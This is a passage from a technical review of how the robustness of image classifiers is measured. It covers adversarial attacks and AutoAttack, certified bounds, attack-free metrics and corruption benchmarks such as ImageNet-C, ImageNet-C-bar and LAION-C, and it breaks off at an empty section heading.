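If an attack makes the network misclassify an image, that image is vulnerable, but an image that the network still classifies correctly may be vulnerable to a perturbation the attack missed. Adding another attack can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability. Starting from a random point within the limit, PGD finds the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss, takes a small step of size $\alpha$, and clips the result back inside the limit:

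$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(z(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of class scores. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes a single step, so it needs less computation than PGD. Gupta and Passerone ran both attacks on a ConvNeXt-L network that correctly classified every clean image in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy was 89.4% under FGSM and 8.4% under PGD.

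PGD is a white-box attack, so it needs the network's weights. A black-box attacker can only query the network, or alter images to fool another network and hope that they also fool the target. These transfer attacks can be a very weak test. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, found that an undefended ResNet-50 kept 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet images that PGD had altered to fool an Inception-v3. When PGD attacked the ResNet-50 directly, accuracy was 0%.

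### When gradients mislead the attack

A white-box attack can also fail because the gradients are useless, a problem known as gradient masking. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this problem to computer arithmetic. While the network still classifies the input correctly, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong classes. If the true class's logit leads by 120, that probability is about $e^{-120}$, or $10^{-52}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

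Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this failure without changing any predictions. One remedy is to divide the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the loss. Yu and colleagues derived a better scaling factor. On three sets of small images, the resulting attack was stronger than attacks using four existing losses.

*Auto-ART* includes a test for gradient masking that detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but the true detection rate is uncertain because the sample is so small.

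### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead alters random square regions of the image, keeping the changes that help.

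An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose two of the attacks each leave 50 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 42 images are classified correctly under both. The robust accuracy is then at most 42%.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. For 11 adversarially trained networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A wide ResNet was more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% vs. 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% vs. 43.1%). The AutoAttack difference is only seven images, so the safest reading is that the ResNet's lead disappeared.

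*RobustBench* made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one specific defense. AutoAttack is less reliable on networks that lack usable gradients, give varying answers to the same input or run an optimization procedure at test time, so the leaderboard excludes them.

An early CIFAR-10 table on the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, shows why a common test was needed. Three published defenses with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% had robust accuracies below 0.3%, about the same as an undefended network. The table also reports robust accuracy as an upper bound. AutoAttack gave 65.88% for the leading network, but the network's designers had measured 65.87% with their own attack, so the leaderboard showed 65.87%.

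The next table gives more recent leaderboard figures, which Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled.

| Images and limit | Networks | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Most robust network: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 93.6 / 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 95.51 / 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 75.13 / 44.78 |
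| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 78.80 / 62.12 |

The top ImageNet model on the leaderboard is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with an added step called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet entries average 8.5 points below standard networks of the same architecture. They average 17.9 points below the best standard classifier, but that comparison mixes different architectures and amounts of training data.

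*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since simple programs can detect the altered images almost perfectly. It also argues that results on CIFAR-10's small images carry over poorly to larger ones. The first objection matters for a complete system that screens its inputs, but the RobustBench leaderboard tests only the classifier.

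### Accuracy against perturbation size

A single limit can hide a lot, so some researchers plot robust accuracy against $\epsilon$. The curve follows from each image's minimum perturbation, the smallest change that makes the network wrong:

$$r(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta)\neq y\},\qquad R(\epsilon)=\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)>\epsilon\big)$$

Suppose five images have minimum perturbations of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9 steps of 1/255. The network already misclassifies the first one, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. Two networks' curves of robust accuracy against the limit can cross, and then which network looks more robust depends on the limit chosen.

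Gupta and Passerone describe finding the minimum perturbation by binary search. If an attack on a picture of a van fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the next try is 6/255. If that succeeds, the search tries 5/255, and so on. The smallest perturbation size that succeeds is an upper bound on $r(x)$, but a failure at 5/255 does not prove that every attack of that size would fail.

The curve also helps check whether the attack works. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack is failing.

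Some papers count any perturbed input that changes the prediction as an adversarial example, even if the original prediction was wrong, so their curves start at 100% instead of at clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the common definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, but on ImageNet the difference at the start of the curve can exceed 20 points.

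### Certified lower bounds

A certificate proves that no change within the limit can cause an error. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each pixel value with the range it could take and calculating the range of every later value. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, inputs centred on $\mu$ and ranges of half-width $r$, the outputs lie within

$$W\mu+b\ \pm\ |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero, and the ranges pass to the next layer.

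Take a tiny network with two pixels and one layer, which scores an image as

$$z_{\text{bus}}=2x_1-x_2,\qquad z_{\text{van}}=x_1-x_2+0.1$$

The image is $x=(0.5,\,0.2)$, which scores 0.8 for "bus" and 0.4 for "van", so the network predicts "bus". With $\epsilon=0.05$, $x_1$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and $x_2$ between 0.15 and 0.25. The lowest possible bus score is $2(0.45)-0.25=0.65$, and the highest possible van score is $0.55-0.15+0.1=0.50$. Since 0.65 is greater than 0.50, no permitted change can change the prediction to "van".

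With $\epsilon=0.1$, the lowest bus score is 0.5 and the highest van score is 0.6, so interval bounds cannot certify the image. But these two scores cannot occur together, because the bus score is lowest when $x_1=0.4$ and the van score is highest when $x_1=0.6$. The actual lead is $z_{\text{bus}}-z_{\text{van}}=x_1-0.1$, which stays positive until $x_1$ has fallen by 0.4, so the network is robust at $\epsilon=0.1$. Interval bounds certify this image only for $\epsilon$ below 0.08, a fifth of the true minimum perturbation.

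Certified accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Intervals usually widen from layer to layer, so certified accuracy can be far below the true robust accuracy for a deep network not trained for certification. Gupta and Passerone note that training for certification often reduces accuracy.

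### CLEVER and Fisher information

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates a lower bound on the minimum perturbation without running an attack. It divides the lead of the true class by the steepest rate at which that lead could shrink near the image:

$$\text{CLEVER}(x)=\min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\hat L_j}$$

In the two-pixel network, the lead is 0.4 and shrinks by at most 1 for each unit of change, so the score is 0.4, which is exactly right. In a real network the slope varies, so CLEVER samples gradients around the image and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope $\hat L_j$. The score is therefore an estimate, not a guarantee. If the samples miss a narrow region where the slope is 6 and the estimate is 2, the score is three times too high.

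Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose another score that needs no attack. The Fisher information matrix describes how strongly small changes to the image alter the network's class probabilities $p$:

$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F(x)\,\delta$$

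The KL divergence on the right measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The largest eigenvalue of $F(x)$ determines how much the worst small change to the image, for a given length, affects these probabilities. One metric averages this eigenvalue over the test images, with lower values meaning more robustness, and another averages its reciprocal. The rank of $F(x)$ is at most the number of classes, so one can compute the eigenvalue without storing the full matrix.

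In experiments on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images, the score correlated strongly with vulnerability to attacks. Zhang and colleagues also derived upper bounds on sensitivity for four architectures. The bounds suggest that DenseNet121 is the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. An upper bound can be loose, so a higher one does not prove that a network is more sensitive, but they report that this trend largely agreed with their measurements.

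A more serious limit is that the metric depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of one class and $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the class scores. If $p=0.9$ and $g$ has length 4, the eigenvalue is 1.44. Multiplying all class scores by 10 leaves every prediction and minimum perturbation unchanged, but the eigenvalue falls to about $5\times10^{-7}$, so the network would appear about three million times more robust. The metric is best used alongside an attack, to compare networks with similar confidence.

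### Neuron, boundary and image metrics

Gupta and Passerone recommend a much wider list of metrics, mostly from the 23-metric framework of Guo and colleagues. The table covers those that do not simply count correct answers.

| Metric | What it measures | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | How much of each neuron's usual output range the test images reach | Parts of the network that a test set never uses | It ignores whether the predictions are right |
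| Image similarity | The size or visibility of successful perturbations | Whether people might notice an attack | It describes the attack more than the network |
| Confidence | The average probability of the wrong or true class after a successful attack | Whether the errors are narrow or confident | Each network is scored on a different set of images |
| Boundary distance 1 | The shortest distance to an error along random directions | Robustness to random noise | It misses the worst direction |
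| Boundary distance 2 | The number of attack steps before an error | Roughly how far an attack has to go | It depends on the attack and its step size |
| Noise insensitivity | The change in loss divided by the size of the perturbation | How smooth the loss is near an image | The loss can change without causing an error |
| Neuron sensitivity | The average change in a neuron's output under attack | Where a disturbance grows inside the network | It depends on the scale of the neuron's output |
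| Neuron uncertainty | The variance of a neuron's output | Which neurons respond unevenly | A useful neuron has to vary between classes |

The two boundary distances can rank networks differently. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Guo and colleagues measured a random-direction distance of 35.2 for the undefended network and only 18.1 to 26.1 for three adversarially trained versions. When they counted attack steps, the undefended network had the lowest score, 2.2, compared with 3.0 to 19.9 for four trained versions. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the most damaging one. If the boundary were flat, a typical random change would have to be nearly 400 times as large as a change in the most damaging direction to cross it.

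Neuron sensitivity depends on the scale of a neuron's output. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's output and halving its outgoing weights doubles its sensitivity without changing any prediction. Comparing versions of one network under the same attack is therefore more reliable than comparing architectures, though retraining can also change the scale.

The evidence that neuron coverage measures robustness is weak. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found limited correlation between the two. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) found no significant gain from using coverage to select training images. Coverage fell in most of the retrained detectors, but these changes did not match the changes in robustness.

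Image similarity also needs careful interpretation. Guo and colleagues conclude that $\ell_\infty$ attacks are harder to see than $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. For the undefended network, average similarity to the clean image was 95.2% under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, 99.1% under $\ell_2$ and 99.9% under $\ell_1$. The comparison also depends on the perturbation limit chosen for each norm.

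Even "adversarial accuracy" is ambiguous in this framework, because its formula for white-box attacks counts errors while its definition for black-box attacks counts correct answers. The published white-box results clearly count correct answers, since the undefended networks score close to zero under strong attacks.

### The fooling rate

The fooling rate compares networks on images that they all classify correctly at first, which removes differences in clean accuracy. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, take the $P$ images that both networks classify correctly and count the $Q$ images that one of them misclassifies after the change:

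$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac{Q}{P}$$

Gupta and Passerone print the formula for the fooling rate as $P/Q$, where $Q$ is the number of correct predictions on the altered images. If a network misclassifies 306 of 1,000 images after an attack, its fooling rate is 30.6%, but the printed formula gives $1000/694=1.44$. If the attack fools the network on every image, the formula divides by zero. When both are measured on the same images, the correct fooling rate is one minus the retention rate.

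### Do adversarial and corruption robustness rise together?

Retraining on adversarial images sometimes improves robustness to corruptions too. In the person-detection study, the improvement averaged 35.9%, almost as much as from retraining on naturally altered images (37.2%). Adversarial images improved robustness to attacks more than naturally altered images did, by 64.2% compared with 60.9%.

Other results show the opposite. For example, adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. Guo and colleagues found that models trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability, resisted attacks on small images but were vulnerable to corruptions. Gupta and Passerone cite a large comparison in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on some out-of-distribution test sets.

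Patch experiments by Gu and colleagues show that two architectures can compare differently on robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size, with the same recipe, and the two models reached similar accuracy on clean images. They then altered some of the 196 patches in each image, either with ImageNet-C's corruptions at the highest severity or with an attack that could change the chosen patches by any amount.

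| Altered patches | ResNet-50 fooling rate (%) | DeiT-small fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2 | 100 |

The transformer was more robust to corruption but much less robust to attack, and a smaller pair of networks gave the same result. Gu and colleagues attribute both differences to self-attention, which can give little weight to a corrupted patch but can also concentrate on an adversarial one. The pixel that most influenced the true class's score was inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50. This supports the explanation, although the most influential pixel was still outside the patch in most cases.

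## Do high scores on these test sets show robustness to unfamiliar images?

A network can score well on ImageNet-C without being robust to unfamiliar damage if its training included similar damage. The augmentation may resemble the test corruptions without being identical to them, or the training images may come from the web and already contain blur, noise and compression. The network could still fail on a kind of damage that neither the training nor the test includes.

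### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie began *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained each network with one simple kind of image alteration, never motion blur, and then tested it on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric alterations, such as shifting the image, did much better than a network trained on clean images, but colour changes didn't help. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and copies with different shifts look like a blur when overlaid.

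To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe an alteration $t$ by its average effect on the features $\hat f$ in a network's last hidden layer:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

An augmentation scheme produces many different alterations. The minimal sample distance runs from the average effect of a corruption $c$ to the nearest alteration in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ from the scheme:

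$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Suppose there are only two features and the corruption's average effect is $(4,0)$. A scheme that produces alterations at $(4,1)$, $(0,3)$ and $(-4,-1)$ has a minimal distance of 1, although its average, $(0,1)$, is 4.1 away. The nearest alteration matters more than the average because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

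They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to a corruption usually gave lower error on it. Brightness was an exception. Some resemblances were less obvious. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of the image, was close to glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels.

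### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentation helps mainly with corruptions that resemble it, its benefit should shrink on dissimilar ones. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects on the features were furthest from those of ImageNet-C. The test set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, a checkerboard of blank squares and concentric sine waves. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection before looking at any results for the augmentation methods.

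The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. The gains are differences from the first row.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
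| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had almost equal gains on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix lost only about two fifths. The gains in the last three rows are less certain because those networks were downloaded and had been trained with different settings.

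Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, so ImageNet-C-bar isn't simply a harder test.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet also lost much of its benefit, even though its repainted photographs look nothing like any of the corruptions, so resemblance does not explain everything. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training helps mostly with high-frequency damage, which is less common in the new set. The averages also depend heavily on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, the error was 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, so these two apparently useful methods made almost no difference. AugMix still did better, at 54.3%.

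Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruption types like any other data and holding out some dissimilar ones for the final test. They consider the four development corruptions in ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

### Is ImageNet-C now too easy?

ImageNet-C leaves little room for improvement for the largest models. *DINOv3* reports a score of 19.6 for its network, where lower is better. Even if this is a plain error rate rather than an mCE, the network classifies about 80% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 88.4% of the clean ones. However, other large networks in the same comparison score up to 40.0, so the test still separates them.

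ImageNet-C is close to saturation for some models and corruptions, but smaller or differently trained models can still score far below the maximum. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under brightness changes and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. *SwordBench* found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across the networks it tested.

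The most direct way to find out how much a web-trained model's score depends on familiar images is to retrain it without them.

### CLIP without drawings and paintings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this for artistic style. They started from 200 million captioned images in LAION and labelled 19,000 of them by hand. They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most drawings and cartoons. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort the whole collection. With thresholds set for 98% precision on validation images, this produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

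Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same CLIP network, a ViT-B/32, from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. They also used the classifiers to remove misplaced pictures from the test sets, such as the natural images in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
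| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. This is strong evidence that CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch come largely from renditions in its training data. On most rendition sets, networks trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as networks trained on equally large random samples of LAION. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, which suggests that more natural photographs would not close the gap. But the network trained without renditions still classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, so some ability carried over from natural images.

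An earlier experiment had suggested that high scores do show robustness, because CLIP still performed well after researchers removed training images that closely resembled particular test images. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so CLIP could still learn from millions of other drawings and paintings.

Renditions in the training data do not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the networks trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. The experiment did not measure how much of CLIP's robustness to blur and noise comes from blurred and noisy training images.

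### Six artificial distortions

Removing every blurred, noisy or compressed picture from a web-scale collection would be much harder than removing drawings. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a test set of six distortions chosen to be rare even on the web, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | What happens to the image | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | Tile size 4 to 28 |
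| Glitched | Regions shift sideways and the colour channels separate | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Short line segments replace the original pixels | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches from other photographs cover it | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

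LAION-C has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which cover 285 ImageNet classes. It contains 131,040 distorted images, made from 273 photographs per class. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B did no better than guessing.

EVA-G, a large transformer, had the best average accuracy at 67.5%, while a ResNet-50 reached 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

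### Is LAION-C unfamiliar or just difficult?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. For one of them, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that blur and noise are familiar, but it does not show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from LAION. Similar pictures could be there too, since photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres online.

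LAION-C was also more difficult for many models. Their accuracy levelled off near the maximum on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but varied widely on LAION-C. However, a test can be difficult because it destroys information, even if the damage is familiar, as in a photograph taken in near darkness.

The third comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network, in this case a CLIP ViT-B, computes features for two collections of images. The FID treats each collection's features as a Gaussian cloud, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how far apart the clouds are:

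$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The feature distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is consistent with the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but stronger damage also moves features further, whether or not the model has seen that damage before. Mintun and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching the difficulty of ImageNet-C-bar to that of ImageNet-C. LAION-C was not matched in this way, so its difficulty and unfamiliarity are harder to separate.

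A fine-tuning experiment helps to separate them. Li and colleagues took a ViT-H trained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs altered with the LAION-C distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
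| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 88%, so most of the original errors were not due to missing information. At the strongest setting of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. This supports the view that much of the difficulty came from a lack of training on such images. Fine-tuning the same model on ImageNet-C's corruptions would strengthen the argument, since training might help a lot there too.

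The experiment doesn't show that the objects are still recognisable. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use what remains of the background. For example, a patch of water might be enough for a model to guess "boat".

The tests differ, but they rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.66. This statistic is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. ImageNet-C therefore helps predict which of two strong models will do better on stranger images.

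### How models compare with people

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each person completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one.

| Distortion | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
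|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, but people still did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people were far more accurate than networks on distorted images. The newer results do not show that the models recognize objects the way people do, because a model can get the right answer from the background.

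Error consistency tests whether two observers make mistakes on the same images. Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80 of 100 images. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 68 images. If they are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80, and $\kappa=(0.80-0.68)/0.32=0.375$. A value of 1 means that their errors fall on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

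Error consistency ($\kappa$) between models and people on LAION-C was no higher than about 0.45, similar to the values for older models on other images. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. This is plausible, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that $\kappa$ cannot be high when two accuracies differ greatly. On the luminance checkerboard, for example, a model with 97.2% accuracy cannot exceed a $\kappa$ of about 0.06 with people who average 53.1%, even if it fails only on images that they also get wrong. Over all six distortions, the limit for EVA-G is about 0.60, so the difference in accuracy probably explains only part of the low agreement.

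LAION-C also has no human reference value. Only one person saw each image, so we don't know how often two people would make the same mistakes.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed an older comparison of 52 models and calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the trials. As in the original study, people agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. But each model's interval overlapped with that of its neighbour in the ranking, so small differences in $\kappa$ are poor evidence that one network is more human-like than another. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracies of around 75%.

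### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

Testing a network on an unfamiliar distortion may reveal little about how it will perform in use, where that distortion may never occur. A motorway camera, for example, will never film a van covered in 1,200 stickers. ImageNet-C's corruptions look more realistic, but how well scores on them predict results on real photographs depends on which results one wants to predict.

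Among the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, robustness to synthetic changes at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for semantic segmentation. They tested Cityscapes-trained networks on ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation between average scores on the two sets was 0.759.

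The two results are compatible because Taori and colleagues adjusted for clean accuracy, while Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, which also reflect how well a network segments clean images. Scores on synthetic corruptions can therefore help someone choose a network for bad weather, even if they don't show whether a particular change made that network more robust.

The correlations for single conditions are much less even:

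| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name does not reliably indicate which real conditions it represents. The low value for night is less surprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

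Names and severity levels are not consistent between test suites either. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compare two programs that apply "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 and show that the same level produces different amounts of blur. They also argue that a detector that handles synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from an out-of-focus lens or a moving camera, because these blurs vary across the image in different ways. They recommend reporting where in the imaging process a defect arises and how much it changes the image.

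The choice of corruptions can change which system looks better. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two learned systems that work out a camera's path from its video, on altered versions of one recorded drive. With ordinary image corruptions, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 settings. With corruptions that take account of depth and other physical effects, DROID-SLAM did better in all 33.

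Thomas and colleagues then compared real drives with combined corruptions, such as rain plus lower contrast. The numbers are DROID-SLAM's advantage over DPVO, in metres, so a negative number means DPVO did better.

| Condition | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 17.96 | 16.40 |
| Winter or fog | 2.27 | 5.15 |
| Evening | 5.51 | −10.85 |

The synthetic test correctly predicted the better system in two of the three real conditions, which is weak evidence because guessing would do at least as well half the time. Each real condition was also tested in only one drive, on a different route, and the ranking of the two systems changed between routes even in clear conditions. The reversal between the two kinds of corruption is better supported because it comes from many settings on the same route.

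To explain such mixed results, Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from synthetic to real damage when the two affect a network's features similarly. Their distance measure could help choose realistic corruptions, but they did not test it on real damage.

### When familiarity is enough

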